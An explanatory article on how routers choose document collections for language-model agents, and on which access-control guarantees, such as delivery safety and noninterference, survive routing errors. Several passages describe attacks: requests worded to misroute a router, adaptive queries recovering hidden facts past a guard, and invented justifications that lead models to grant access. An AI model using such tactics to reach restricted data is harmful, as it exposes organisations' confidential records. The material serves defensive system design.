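# Probabilistic routing of information to language-model agents and the access guarantees it can break

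## How a request becomes the text an agent reads, and what access control promises

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a person by requesting information and using tools. It might draft a proposal, update a customer record or look up the terms of last year's contract. The model was trained on text that normally excludes an organisation's own contracts, meeting notes and price lists, so other software has to find the documents relevant to each task and add them to the model's input. Increasingly, that software includes a router, which selects the document collections to search based on the wording of a request.

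This kind of routing is probabilistic because the router makes a best estimate of what a request is about and is sometimes wrong. Access control, the rules for who may read what, has no acceptable error rate, because a payroll file that reaches the wrong reader even once has leaked. Yet the router's estimate determines which documents are checked against the access rules, and later steps rank and shorten the documents that pass.

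The standard technique for supplying documents to a model is retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a request arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and copies them into the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) points out that the application, not the user, chooses this material. A user who opens a file on a shared drive has chosen that file and passed any access check the drive applies. Retrieval software selects a passage because it resembles the request, which does not show who may read it.

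Space in the prompt is limited, and operators pay for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads. They therefore set a token budget, which is the maximum amount of text the system may deliver for one request. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search gives an example of a collection of 10,000 passages of about 500 tokens each, in which the service typically compares up to 150 candidates per request. A budget of 8,000 tokens would hold sixteen of them, so the system would have to leave out the rest.

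### Roles and labels

Organisations usually assign reading rights by job. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) turned this practice into a family of reference models. The simplest has users, roles, permissions and sessions. One table assigns users to roles and another assigns permissions to roles. A user opens a session, activates some of their roles, and has all the permissions of those roles for that session. When an employee moves from sales to HR, an administrator changes that person's row in the first table and doesn't have to change anything on the files. Permissions in this model can only grant access, so users can access only what a permission allows.

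Sandhu and colleagues treated a user as a human being but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". This now happens in practice when an agent opens a session under the role of the person it works for. In the same article, they warn that role-based control does not check its own configuration. A security officer can set up roles that grant far more access than the job requires, and the mechanism will still enforce them.

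For documents, the permission table often consists of labels. Each label is attached to a document or passage and lists the roles that may read it. The permission check follows a fixed rule: deliver the document if the requester's role is on the label, and refuse otherwise. The check does not use a language model, and the same inputs always give the same answer.

### One request, step by step

*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes an architecture for delivering an organisation's knowledge to agents, and a prototype of 3,711 lines of Python. The paper appeared in April 2026, and a November revision corrected its evaluation. The architecture is named after Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across many machines according to a manifest, which is a written description of the desired state. Context Kubernetes applies the same idea to documents. Administrators write sources, access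 rules and routing settings in a manifest, and the system is meant to keep actual practice in line with it.

The prototype has been tested on an invented consulting firm with ten people, three clients and eight files, and nobody has deployed it at a real organisation. The files fall into five domains: clients, sales, delivery, HR and finance. Each domain is a body of documents under one set of access rules. The agent in the tests works for a sales representative, whose role may not read HR or finance. Eight files are far too few to measure how well a router performs, but they are enough to expose a mechanism, and anyone can check by hand which ones the agent should receive.

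A unit is the smallest piece of content that the system delivers. It has six parts: the content itself, a type, metadata such as author and date, a version, a vector, and a label, which is the set π of roles that may read the unit. Suppose the sales representative has a call with a client named Henderson, and the agent needs the history of what the firm has charged.

1. The agent sends its request to the router under a session that carries the sales role. It describes what it needs and gives no file path.
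2. The router parses the intent, meaning that it works out from the wording what the request is about. The prototype does this by matching words against keyword lists for seven domains. It can also call a small language model, GPT-4o mini. A question about a client and prices goes to sales.
3. The sales connectors search their sources. A connector is an adapter between the system and one place where documents live, such as a file repository or a database. It turns each matching file into a unit and attaches the label.
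4. The permission check compares the session's role with each label and drops every unit that does not list the role.
5. The router ranks the surviving units.
6. The router cuts the ranked list to the token budget, and what remains enters the agent's prompt.

Mouzouni condenses this sequence into the definition of a context endpoint, the interface through which an agent asks for knowledge. Given a request q, a session ω and an agent profile α, the endpoint returns a set of units:

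ε(q, ω, α) → {u₁, …, uₖ}

subject to three conditions:

- role(α) ∈ π(uᵢ) for every unit: the label lists the requester's role;
- fresh(uᵢ) for every unit: the content has not passed its expiry;
- |u₁| + … + |uₖ| ≤ B: the total length stays within the token budget B.

The prototype enforces the role condition and the budget. It does not yet enforce freshness. Every unit reaches the filter with the default status "fresh", so the filter never removes anything. The role condition is also coarser than in the intended architecture. An agent has its own profile, narrower than its user's rights, but the prototype checks that profile only before the agent acts. For reading, it only compares the role with the label.

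Any selection of fresh, permitted units that fits the budget satisfies the definition's three conditions, even if it is useless to the agent and regardless of why it was chosen. An empty response also satisfies them.

The ranking determines which units the agent receives. The paper's sample manifest sets a budget of 8,000 tokens and weights four signals: 0.40 for semantic relevance (how closely the unit's meaning matches the request), 0.30 for recency, 0.20 for authority and 0.10 for relevance to the particular user. The following example uses two invented candidates for the Henderson request and assumes that the ranking is a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1. The signed contract is two years old and scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.65. Notes from last week's meeting score 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9, which gives 0.24 + 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.71. The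 notes rank higher, so if the budget has room for only one of the two, the agent never sees the contract. Whether the agent receives a permitted document therefore depends on which other documents compete for the same budget.

Systems put these steps in different orders. Mouzouni's prototype checks permissions after the connectors have searched and before the final ranking. Post-filtering is the most common approach, according to the documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system. The database returns its best matches from the whole collection, and the software then checks each match and discards those the user may not read. In the documentation's example, a search returns three documents, but the user may read only one of them. In pre-filtering, the software first gets the list of documents the user may read, then searches only those.

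In Microsoft's commercial pipeline, a language model splits a complex question into smaller queries and selects the sources. The service then runs the queries in parallel, reranks the results and merges them. At the lowest effort setting, the pipeline skips the model and sends the question straight to the sources.

### Two guarantees

Delivery safety is the guarantee that no unit reaches a requester whose role may not read it. Noninterference is the stronger guarantee that nothing the requester observes depends on material the requester may not read. Delivery safety covers only the documents delivered, while noninterference also covers their order, scores and number, any accompanying message and, if the requester can measure it, the response time.

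Write D for a document collection, r for the requester's role, and D|r for the part of D whose labels include r. Let R(q, r, D) stand for everything the requester observes after sending request q. The two guarantees are then:

- Delivery safety: for every q and D, each unit u in R(q, r, D) has r ∈ π(u).
- Noninterference: for every q, D and D′, if D|r = D′|r, then R(q, r, D) = R(q, r, D′).

In words, two collections that differ only in restricted units must yield the same response. A system can meet the condition on delivery and fail this one. Let the sales agent search for "redundancies", when no file it may read contains the word:

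- HR has no file on redundancies, and the response is "0 results".
- HR has one such file, and the response is "0 results, 1 withheld".

Neither response included a restricted document, but the sales team can infer from the second that HR has written something about redundancies, and often that fact is what needs to be kept secret.

Mouzouni acknowledges that an agent may infer restricted information from the absence or shape of a response, and calls this a known limitation of any access-control system that returns partial results. That claim is too broad, because a system that computes its entire response from D|r also returns partial results, and the content of its responses cannot vary with the rest of D. The problem arises when a system uses restricted units in the computation and removes them afterwards.

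The concept goes back to *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982), which models a system as a machine that receives commands from users and shows each user an output. For a sequence of commands w, P(w) is the same sequence with every command from a group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w, u sees the same output after w as after P(w). One example in the paper concerns the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If those commands do not interfere with u, and F did not exist at the start, then u will always be told that F does not exist, whatever other people have done with it.

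That definition is about commands, whereas a router searches documents that are already in place. *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, states the model's assumptions that the initial state holds nothing sensitive and that information enters only through commands. The slides also include the question of how to model a system of files that store sensitive information. One answer is to treat the filing of each restricted document as a command by the department that owns it. Deleting those commands leaves D|r, the collection without its restricted documents.

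The version with two collections follows the usual method of proof. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes this method as running a program twice, changing nothing but the secret input, and showing that both runs look the same to an attacker. Here the confidential input is the restricted part of the collection.

The deletion version and the two-collection version agree. Suppose that removing the restricted units never changes a response. Then, whenever D|r = D′|r,

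R(q, r, D) = R(q, r, D|r) = R(q, r, D′|r) = R(q, r, D′).

Noninterference is the stronger guarantee because it also prevents a system from delivering restricted units, provided the system delivers only units from the collection it searches. D|r is one of the collections with which D has to agree, so the response on D must equal the response on D|r. Since D|r contains nothing restricted, neither response can include a restricted unit.

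When the router contains a language model, the same request can produce different responses even if the documents stay the same, so equality has to hold between the probabilities of the possible responses. Sabelfeld and Myers list probabilistic channels among the ways a system can leak, and consider them dangerous when an attacker can run a computation repeatedly and study the statistics. An agent can repeat the computation by sending the same request a thousand times.

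The two guarantees also need different tests. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats access control as a property of individual executions and noninterference as a property of the whole set of executions a system can produce. An auditor with correct labels can identify each breach of delivery safety from its own entry in the delivery log. To find a breach of noninterference, a tester has to run the same request against different collections and compare the responses. The message "0 results, 1 withheld" is a leak only because a different HR folder would have produced "0 results".

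Clarkson and Schneider also show that a specification can satisfy a confidentiality policy while one of its implementations violates that policy. In their example, the specification allows a system to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit meets the specification but reveals the secret.

The endpoint definition in Context Kubernetes leaves a choice of the same kind. An implementation could return the price list when a certain HR file exists and the client profile when it does not, and still meet all three conditions. Rushby (1992) objected to this weakness in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, arguing that access-control formulations admit perverse interpretations that satisfy the letter of a policy but defeat its intent. A ranking formula or a cut-off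 can make results depend on the HR file in this way by accident, even though no sensible engineer would do so on purpose.

Some leaks fall outside both guarantees. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside inference from information the user is authorised to see. If a client's email in the sales folder mentions that a consultant is about to resign, the sales agent learns something HR may regard as confidential, even though no retrieval rule has failed. Neither guarantee governs what happens after delivery. As Sabelfeld and Myers observe, access checks restrict the release of information but not its propagation, so an agent that has properly received a contract can still paste it into the wrong email.

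### Where the check has to stand

Two design principles have guided protection mechanisms since the 1970s. Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized, and to update any remembered results when permissions change. Fail-safe defaults require a system to deny access unless specified conditions permit it, instead of allowing access unless a rule excludes it. Mistakes are easier to notice under this default because an error in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody complains about, whereas an error in a mechanism that blocks access lets people through and may never be noticed in ordinary use.

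For a retrieval pipeline, complete mediation means checking permissions on every unit for every request, whether the unit came from the right domain, from a wrong one after a routing error, or from another domain under a sharing agreement. Routing cannot be relied on for protection, even though Mouzouni defines a domain as an isolation boundary, because routers send a sizeable share of requests to the wrong domain. If the labels are correct and the check covers every unit, a routing error can make the sales agent miss a useful document but cannot give it access to the payroll. The check does not protect noninterference in the same way, because it examines units one at a time and does not undo the effect that a rejected unit has already had on the search.

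Context Kubernetes follows the principle of fail-safe defaults in two places. Its labels list only the roles that may read a unit, so no role can read a unit with an empty label. Its design goals also require the system to fail closed, which means denying all requests when the component that checks permissions is unavailable. Mouzouni presents this as a commitment that an implementation must meet and test, and does not prove it.

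Denying access by default protects files with missing labels, but not files with wrong ones. In the April evaluation, connectors labelled every file they fetched with their own roles, so the sales agent received HR and finance documents even though every permission check passed. Labels can also be incomplete. Microsoft supports up to 1,000 permission entries per file from SharePoint, its document-sharing product, and warns that Azure AI Search may not enforce entries beyond such limits. An authorised reader who is shut out because a grant was lost will probably report it, but someone who can open a file they should not see because a restriction was lost has little reason to.

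## Why a model that interprets requests cannot guarantee access

The definition of delivery safety begins with "for every q and D", so it covers requests a sales representative types in a hurry, requests nobody thought of during testing, and requests an attacker words to mislead the router.

Developers can estimate how often a model that parses intent makes mistakes. They collect a sample of requests, label each with the right domain, run the model and count its errors. This gives an error rate for requests like those in the sample. An organisation can use that rate to decide whether the model is useful for routing, but not to guarantee that it will send every request to the right domain.

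Context Kubernetes is supposed to provide guarantees, yet its design lets a probabilistic component decide where to search. Mouzouni calls this the "LLM-in-the-loop tension" and warns that a misread request may cross domain boundaries or return irrelevant material. Whether a misreading causes an access breach or just unhelpful results depends on what the rest of the system does with the model's answer.

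### How small error rates add up

Suppose a router misreads each request with probability p, independently of the others. It handles n requests without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If mistakes are independent, a model that is 99.9% accurate has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 requests. With an error rate of one in a million and 1,000 requests a day, the chance is 31% over a year. Real requests are not independent, because an agent that receives a useless answer tends to rephrase and try again, and similar wordings tend to fail together. Dependence changes the chance of at least one mistake, but the expected number of mistakes is still the error rate multiplied by the number of requests.

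Testing lowers the upper bound on p slowly. If a router passes n independent tests without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a mistake bound the error rate at 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million such tests, and someone has to know the correct answer to each.

Even then, the bound applies only to requests like those tested. *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026) describes a competition entry that answered questions about Ukrainian documents. The team added a classifier that assigned each question to a domain and restricted the search to that domain's documents. On the public leaderboard, which covered two domains, the classifier was almost perfect and the team got its best score. The private leaderboard introduced a third domain, the classifier sent questions to the wrong documents,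 and the entry dropped from first place to fifth. The team could not have predicted this by testing more questions from the first two domains.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their requests. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on defences for retrieval-augmented generation. Only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adapt them to the responses, while 51 allowed a single query. Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that removes phrases copied from protected documents. It cut verbatim copying of 20-token passages to 0.0%, but an attacker with three adaptive queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

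### Repeatable mistakes

A router with no randomness, such as one based on keywords, can still make mistakes. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering assistant for company filings that refuses to give investment advice. Because of its keyword rules, the assistant also consistently refused questions about "share buybacks", apparently because the rules matched the "buy" in "buybacks", until the developers made them match whole words only.

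A language model can behave in much the same way. Its temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each word. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely word, so it will usually give the same answer to a repeated request, even if that answer is wrong.

Mouzouni suggests three ways to ease the tension: falling back to keyword rules when the model is unsure, storing the model's classifications for reuse, and training small specialised models. Keyword rules replace one source of mistakes with another. Storing a classification makes it repeatable, and a specialised model may lower p. Mouzouni concedes that none of these fully resolves the tension. They fall short because each changes how often or how predictably the router errs, while the guarantee must hold whatever errors the router makes.

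An attacker can resend the same request to a router that errs at random until one attempt succeeds, and the formula above gives the odds. If the router is repeatable, the attacker must first find a wording that it misroutes, but can then reuse that wording indefinitely.

### How often routers choose correctly

In Mouzouni's tests, the keyword rules routed 70.2% of 47 queries to the right domain, and 63% of a set of 200. GPT-4o mini reached 75% on the set of 200 and added about 1.4 seconds to each query. At 75% accuracy, ten independent requests have a 94% chance of including at least one misroute.

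These samples are small. Even if the 47 queries were a random sample of real ones, 33 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy between 56% and 81%. The larger set adds less evidence than 200 independent queries would, because 153 of its queries are paraphrases made from templates of the original 47.

The same run cannot show whether the better classifier helps the agent find documents. Mouzouni carried it out with the mislabelling connectors of the April evaluation. Suppose the sales agent asks about parental leave:

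- The keyword router wrongly picks sales. The sales connector fetches the HR policy and labels it as readable by sales, so the agent receives it and the test counts a success.
- GPT-4o mini correctly picks HR. The HR connector labels the policy for HR only, so the permission check drops it and the test counts a failure.

A better classifier can therefore lower the retrieval score. Mouzouni leaves a repeat with correct labels to future work.

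Other teams have measured newer and stronger models on different tasks. Rajpurohit and colleagues compared keyword rules, the general-purpose model Mistral-7B and a small model built only for routing as ways for their assistant to choose among five routes for 60 questions. *OmniRetrieval* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current commercial models could pick the right knowledge base out of 309 after reading a description of each. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) has 815 tasks, most of which need several databases, and counts a success only when the model names exactly the required set from a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases.

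| Study | Choice | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mouzouni | One domain, 200 queries | Keyword rules 63%; GPT-4o mini 75% |
| Rajpurohit and colleagues | One of 5 routes | Mistral-7B 52%; keyword rules 65%; specialised model 85% |
| Baek and colleagues | One of 309 knowledge bases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 60%; GPT-5.4 65%; Gemini 3.1 Pro 68% |
| Luo and colleagues | Exact set of databases, fixed evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol 24%; Claude Opus 5 24% |
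| Luo and colleagues | Exact set of databases, repeated catalogue searches | Claude Opus 5 60%; GPT-5.6 Sol 61% |

Choosing among a few departments is much easier than choosing among 309 knowledge bases or naming an exact set, so the rows do not form a ranking. Comparisons within each study are more informative. A general-purpose model did worse than keyword rules in the financial assistant, and a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters made decisions no better than one with 7 billion. In the database tasks, letting a model search the catalogue repeatedly made a far larger difference than the choice between the two leading models. Part of the remaining error in those tasks comes from requests with two possible readings, and the best score rose to 66% when Luo and colleagues left these out.

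These figures do not show how often a router would err at a particular company. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) relies mainly on public benchmarks because companies keep their routing logs confidential. Its test requests are mostly single prompts, whereas real requests are often vague or depend on earlier conversation. Some developers do not measure routing at all. *DCD* (2026) presents a system in which a language model picks the domain. The paper warns that a wrong choice confines the search to the wrong part of the knowledge base, but it reports only the quality of the final answers.

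Routers will probably improve, and an organisation with a narrow set of domains may already get much better results than these. The effect of a misroute on access depends on which of three ways the router is connected to the permission check.

### When the route itself grants access

The simplest system gives the agent whatever the chosen source returns. If the router classifies a request as belonging to HR, the HR connector finds matching files and the agent receives them without any check of whether its role allows access to them.

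In this design, every misroute into a restricted domain that finds a file is a violation, so even a low rate of such errors will produce violations over enough requests. Greater accuracy would not fix the problem. In Mouzouni's set of 47 queries, 12 have relevant files only in HR or finance, and a perfect router would send those 12 to the restricted domains and deliver the files it found to the sales agent.

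*Securing the Agent* (2026) uses the term "relevance-authorization gap" for the difference between what is relevant and what is permitted. Its experiments tested a system shared by several customers, or tenants, whose search ranked documents by relevance without checking permissions. Between 98% and 100% of the probes returned another tenant's data.

### When a fixed check follows the route

Context Kubernetes places its permission check after the search. Write f(q) for the sources the router picks for request q, and S(q, f(q)) for the units the search finds there. The permission check keeps the set

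C = {u ∈ S(q, f(q)) : r ∈ π(u)}

Ranking and truncation then reorder C and remove some of its members. They add nothing, so every delivered unit belongs to C and has the role r on its label.

This argument does not depend on any property of f, so the conclusion holds even if the router is 63% accurate, answers at random, or is under an attacker's complete control. At worst, the router searches HR for the sales agent and the check discards everything it finds. The proof does require that the role come from the authenticated session rather than the request, that the check cover every unit, that later steps fetch nothing more, and that the labels be correct, a condition the April evaluation did not meet.

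When a query is misrouted, the agent now misses relevant results. After Mouzouni corrected the connectors, the sales agent received no HR or finance files, as the rule guarantees. But only 21 of the 35 queries it was entitled to have answered returned a relevant file. Many questions about clients went to the sales domain, while the client profiles were in another. Adding the profiles as a second source for sales raised the number to 28.

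Baek and colleagues measured the same kind of loss with better models. The system's retrieval score was 42% when GPT-5.4 picked a single knowledge base and 62% when the experimenters supplied the right one. Imperfect routing caused the 20-point difference, which appears entirely as missing or wrong answers.

### When the parsed intent feeds the check

Some access rules depend on why a person wants the information. A manager may read salaries to prepare the payroll but not to satisfy curiosity, and the manager's role label is the same in both cases. A system can try to enforce such a rule by having a model infer the purpose from the wording of the request and pass it to the access check. The check is still a fixed rule, but one of its inputs is now a guess, so its decisions again have an error rate. The rate that matters is how often the model reports a permitted purpose when the real purpose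 is forbidden.

A model that interprets requests may rely on the purpose the requester states, so an attacker can make up a plausible purpose to try to gain access. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on whether apps should receive permissions such as access to a user's location. Every model agreed with the majority of human participants on tasks that clearly needed the permission, but agreement ranged from 60% to 87% on discretionary tasks. For some requests that were clearly unnecessary, a plausible justification was enough to make some models grant access.

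A model can make nearly every individual decision correctly and still get many whole requests wrong. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model inferred which permissions each of 60 tasks required, and the researchers compared its choices with human labels. After they reviewed the disagreements, 98.8% of the individual decisions matched, but the complete set of permissions matched for only 85.0% of tasks, up from 68.3% before the review. Each task involved about 11 decisions, so if errors were independent, a 98.8% match rate would produce complete matches for roughly 88% of tasks. The reviewers attributed half of the 20 original disagreements to errors by the human labellers.

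How much damage a wrong guess does depends on how the rule combines it with the role. Let p̂ be the purpose the model infers and ρ(u) the purposes for which unit u may serve. A system can require both conditions or accept either:

- Both: deliver u if r ∈ π(u) and p̂ ∈ ρ(u).
- Either: deliver u if r ∈ π(u) or p̂ ∈ ρ(u).

When a rule requires both a permitted role and a permitted purpose, accepting a wrong purpose can let a manager misuse salaries that the manager's role may read, but it cannot show them to the sales agent. Delivery safety still holds, and only the limit on purpose is probabilistic. When either condition is enough, a sales agent can read the payroll by giving a convincing reason.

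### Which guarantees depend on the router

Safe delivery depends on the router when the route, or an intent parsed from the request, can grant access by itself. A fixed check on role and label removes that dependence if it makes the final decision on every unit.

The router can break noninterference even when the fixed check works perfectly. The router built by Baek and colleagues reads a description of every source before choosing. Suppose a company uses one like it, and HR adds a database described as "redundancy planning". A sales request that mentions redundancies used to go to the sales files and return an email from a client. It now goes to HR, where the check discards everything, and the agent receives an empty response. No restricted unit reached the agent, but one changed the response it received. To avoid this, the router, like the search and the ranking, must use only D|r.

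| Guarantee | Does it depend on the router? |
|---|---|
| No unit reaches a role that its label excludes | No, if a fixed check covers every unit |
| Nothing the requester observes depends on restricted units | Yes, if restricted material can influence the route |
| People use information only for permitted purposes | Yes, if the system infers the purpose from the request |
| The agent receives the permitted documents it needs | Yes |
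| The response fits the token budget | No, because ordinary code counts the tokens |

Mouzouni's tension is therefore narrower than its description suggests. If the labels are correct, the prototype's own design removes it for delivery safety, but it remains for the quality of the results, noninterference and any rule about purpose.

### Learned filters and fixed filters

Some developers have gone further than routing and let a model make the access decisions. Liu and colleagues see a sharp divide between such learned filters and deterministic permission checks, and they illustrate it with two studies. Those studies support the divide less clearly than presenting them together suggests.

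*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions of 603 Dungeons & Dragons spells in place of company documents, and character classes such as wizard and cleric in place of job roles. A language model works out which roles could reasonably ask each question and compares them with the user's role, so the access check depends on the model's interpretation of the question. A second filter, using the same model, inspects the answer. Of the 389 test queries, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128.

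The best of four models reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked queries that should have been blocked, with recall, the share of forbidden queries that the system blocked. A static filter, which checks whether each spell's tags include the user's role, scored between 0.93 and 0.94.

The most important number for access is how many forbidden queries got through, which the averages don't show. With the best model, the learned filter had a recall of 0.91, so it let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden queries. The static filter let through about 5 with the same model writing the answers. A stricter learned filter, using Llama 3.1, raised recall to 0.93 but still let through about 18 forbidden queries and refused roughly 80 of the 128 legitimate ones.

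Lorenzo and colleagues trace the static filter's errors to a similarity threshold that kept the search from finding some documents, and to the answering model, which knew the game from its training and sometimes described forbidden spells from memory. Answers from memory count as leaks in this test, although no restricted document reached anyone. None of the errors came from comparing roles with tags, so the experiment understates how well that fixed comparison performed. The experiment's main weakness as evidence is that its four models were small enough for a company to run on its own machines, and larger models might close part of the gap. Lorenzo and colleagues doubt that the learned filter would suit settings that require absolute guarantees, such as classified documents.

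The other study, Budigi and Sirigiri's *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), compared two ways of separating 20 tenants in a collection of 50,000 documents. In one, application code filtered the results after the search, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's data. In the other, the database itself excluded forbidden rows, and no query leaked. Liu and colleagues cite this as the success of deterministic checks, but both systems used fixed filters, and the leaks came from bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri simulated in the application code. The experiment tested where to put a fixed filter and did not compare fixed filters with learned ones.

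Finding no leaks in 1,000 queries is also weak evidence by itself. By the 3/n rule, it bounds the leak rate at about 0.3%, which does not exclude the rival system's 0.2%. The stronger argument is that the database applies the tenant condition before it returns any row. However, the paper's sample query contains that condition in its own text, so a programmer could forget to include it. Row-level security in the strict sense attaches the condition to the table, so it applies to every query whatever the programmer writes.

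The claim that a fixed check works on every input is supported by its rule, which is short enough that a reader can see it return "refuse" whenever the role is missing from the label. Tests alone would be weaker evidence. Mouzouni tested the prototype's permission engine on seven cases and found no unauthorised delivery, but that result by itself would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%. Programmers still make mistakes in such code, but they can find a bug, correct it and know that the correction applies to all later requests. Nobody can yet read a language model's weights in that way, and the model's accuracy can shift with small changes in wording. One confidentiality filter in the survey by Liu and colleagues caught only 74% of what it should have when users left out the name of the project they were asking about.

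### The dispute over probabilistic guarantees

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a "category error" to give a probabilistic model work that has to be done exactly. They separate steps that must run exactly as specified, such as loops, branches and the order of operations, from steps with no single correct output, such as summarising a text or interpreting a sentence. Ordinary programs do the first kind perfectly, and a model is good at the second. In their example, an agent has to fetch and summarise eight web pages. A three-line loop visits each page once, whereas a model running the loop may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes per step, but the mistakes still accumulate over a long enough run.

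Qi and colleagues' experiments measured task completion, not access. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, their system completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the public leaderboard, the same model reached 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two systems may differ in more than whether code or the model controls the loop. Still, dividing the work between code and a model also suits access control. Comparing a role with a list is an exact operation and belongs in code, while deciding what a request is about takes interpretation and can go to a model. Qi and colleagues also accept that open-ended research with no known structure may benefit from leaving control to the model.

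The opposing argument is that exact rules cannot express every relevant restriction. Google Cloud sells a service in which a language model compares each action an agent proposes with the user's request and with rules written in plain English. In one of its examples, a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the agent then proposes to send an email. A role check would allow this because the agent has permission to send email. Detecting that the email is unrelated to the request requires interpreting the request.

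Another of Google's examples, a rule that forbids automatic refunds above $75, illustrates the category error instead, because a single numerical comparison in code would enforce it without fail. Google presents the service as an addition to ordinary access control and does not let it override that control's refusals. A mistake by the model can therefore block a legitimate action or miss a suspicious one, but it cannot give the agent a permission the agent lacked.

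Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, defend probabilistic guarantees in general terms. They argue that no single safeguard can certify an agent, because the necessary information arrives in stages. Before acting, a system can check a plan against the user's intent and the rules. Only after observing its surroundings can it tell whether conditions permit the plan, and only during execution can it tell whether the movements themselves are safe. Their main example is a robot in a care home. They give each stage its own layer with its own probability of success, and combine the three with a bound that holds whether or not failures are independent:

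Pr(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each succeed with probability 0.999, all three succeed with probability at least 0.997. Bensalem and colleagues agree that a yes-or-no guarantee is better where it is achievable, but they consider it out of reach for a whole system that contains a language model and acts in an uncertain world. Their argument is convincing for a robot, and for rules about purpose, since no label records what a person intends. It does not apply to delivery safety, which one can prove without assuming anything about the model.

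Layered guarantees also depend on measurements that are hard to make. The standard statistics assume independent trials, but each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it. Uncertainty about each layer adds to the uncertainty about the whole, and any change of model requires new measurements. Layers that share a model may also fail on the same inputs. In the care-home design, each layer guards against a different danger, so overlapping failures only make the calculated bound too cautious.

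Overlap has the opposite effect when two filters guard against the same leak, because the leak then happens only if both miss it. Lorenzo and colleagues' results allow a rough check. With their best model, filtering only the questions missed 40% of forbidden queries, and filtering only the answers missed 13%. If the misses were independent, the two filters together would miss about 5%, but they missed 9%. For the other three models, independence predicts 7%, 8% and 4%, and the combined filters missed 12%, 10% and 7%. Multiplying the error rates of two filters that run on one model can make a system look almost twice as safe as it is.

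One practical weakness of fixed rules is that somebody has to write them. A company might give this job to a model, and *RAISE* (2026) tested how well current models write such policies. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive permissions and 20.3% of those for excessive restrictions, while Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%. Both models had higher failure rates for excessive permissions, the more dangerous error. But an administrator can read and test a written policy before it takes effect, which isn't possible when a model decides on each request as it arrives.

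## What happens to ambiguous requests

Mouzouni gives "Get me the Henderson context" as an example of a request that takes judgement. Suppose the firm has a client called Henderson, an employee called Henderson and an unpaid invoice with that name on it. The client profile is in the clients domain, the employee's file in HR and the invoice in finance. The router cannot determine from the wording which one the agent needs.

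A model that parses intent can score each reading of a request, say 0.48 for clients, 0.31 for HR and 0.21 for finance. Many systems act on the top reading only if its score reaches a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the router searches clients, but with a threshold of 0.6 it uses its fallback, which is whatever the system does when no reading scores high enough. An administrator can therefore change what the agent receives by editing the threshold.

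Selective classification lets a classifier decline to answer. It is measured by coverage, the share of requests the classifier answers, and by accuracy on those it answers. *Act2Intention* (2026) reports both for software that watches what someone does on a phone, guesses what they want next and carries it out. When the software acted on every guess, 22.7% of its attempts succeeded. With a threshold of 0.60, it acted on 40% of its guesses and 29.4% of those succeeded. With a threshold of 0.80, it acted on 14% and 34.6% of those succeeded.

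A router can resolve some ambiguity by using the requester's role or earlier conversation. For example, if it considers only what a sales representative may read, one Henderson remains. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that searches internal documentation for the ATLAS experiment at the physics laboratory CERN. The assistant keeps the last several exchanges, and a small model uses them to rewrite a follow-up question so that it makes sense by itself.

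### What the router can do instead of guessing

Mouzouni proposes keyword rules as the fallback when the model's confidence is low, but they suit the Henderson request poorly because it contains a name and the word "context", neither of which points to a domain. Keyword rules fail open, meaning that the system continues despite the doubt. As with any misroute, if a fixed check covers every unit, a wrong guess only makes the results less relevant, but it can deliver the employee's file if the route itself grants access.

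Mouzouni lists lower routing quality on ambiguous requests as the drawback of this fallback, based on reasoning rather than measurement. The paper's experiments used only the keyword router, and the separate trial of GPT-4o mini used the model in place of the rules for all 200 queries instead of sending the doubtful ones to the rules. The paper also gives no value for the threshold.

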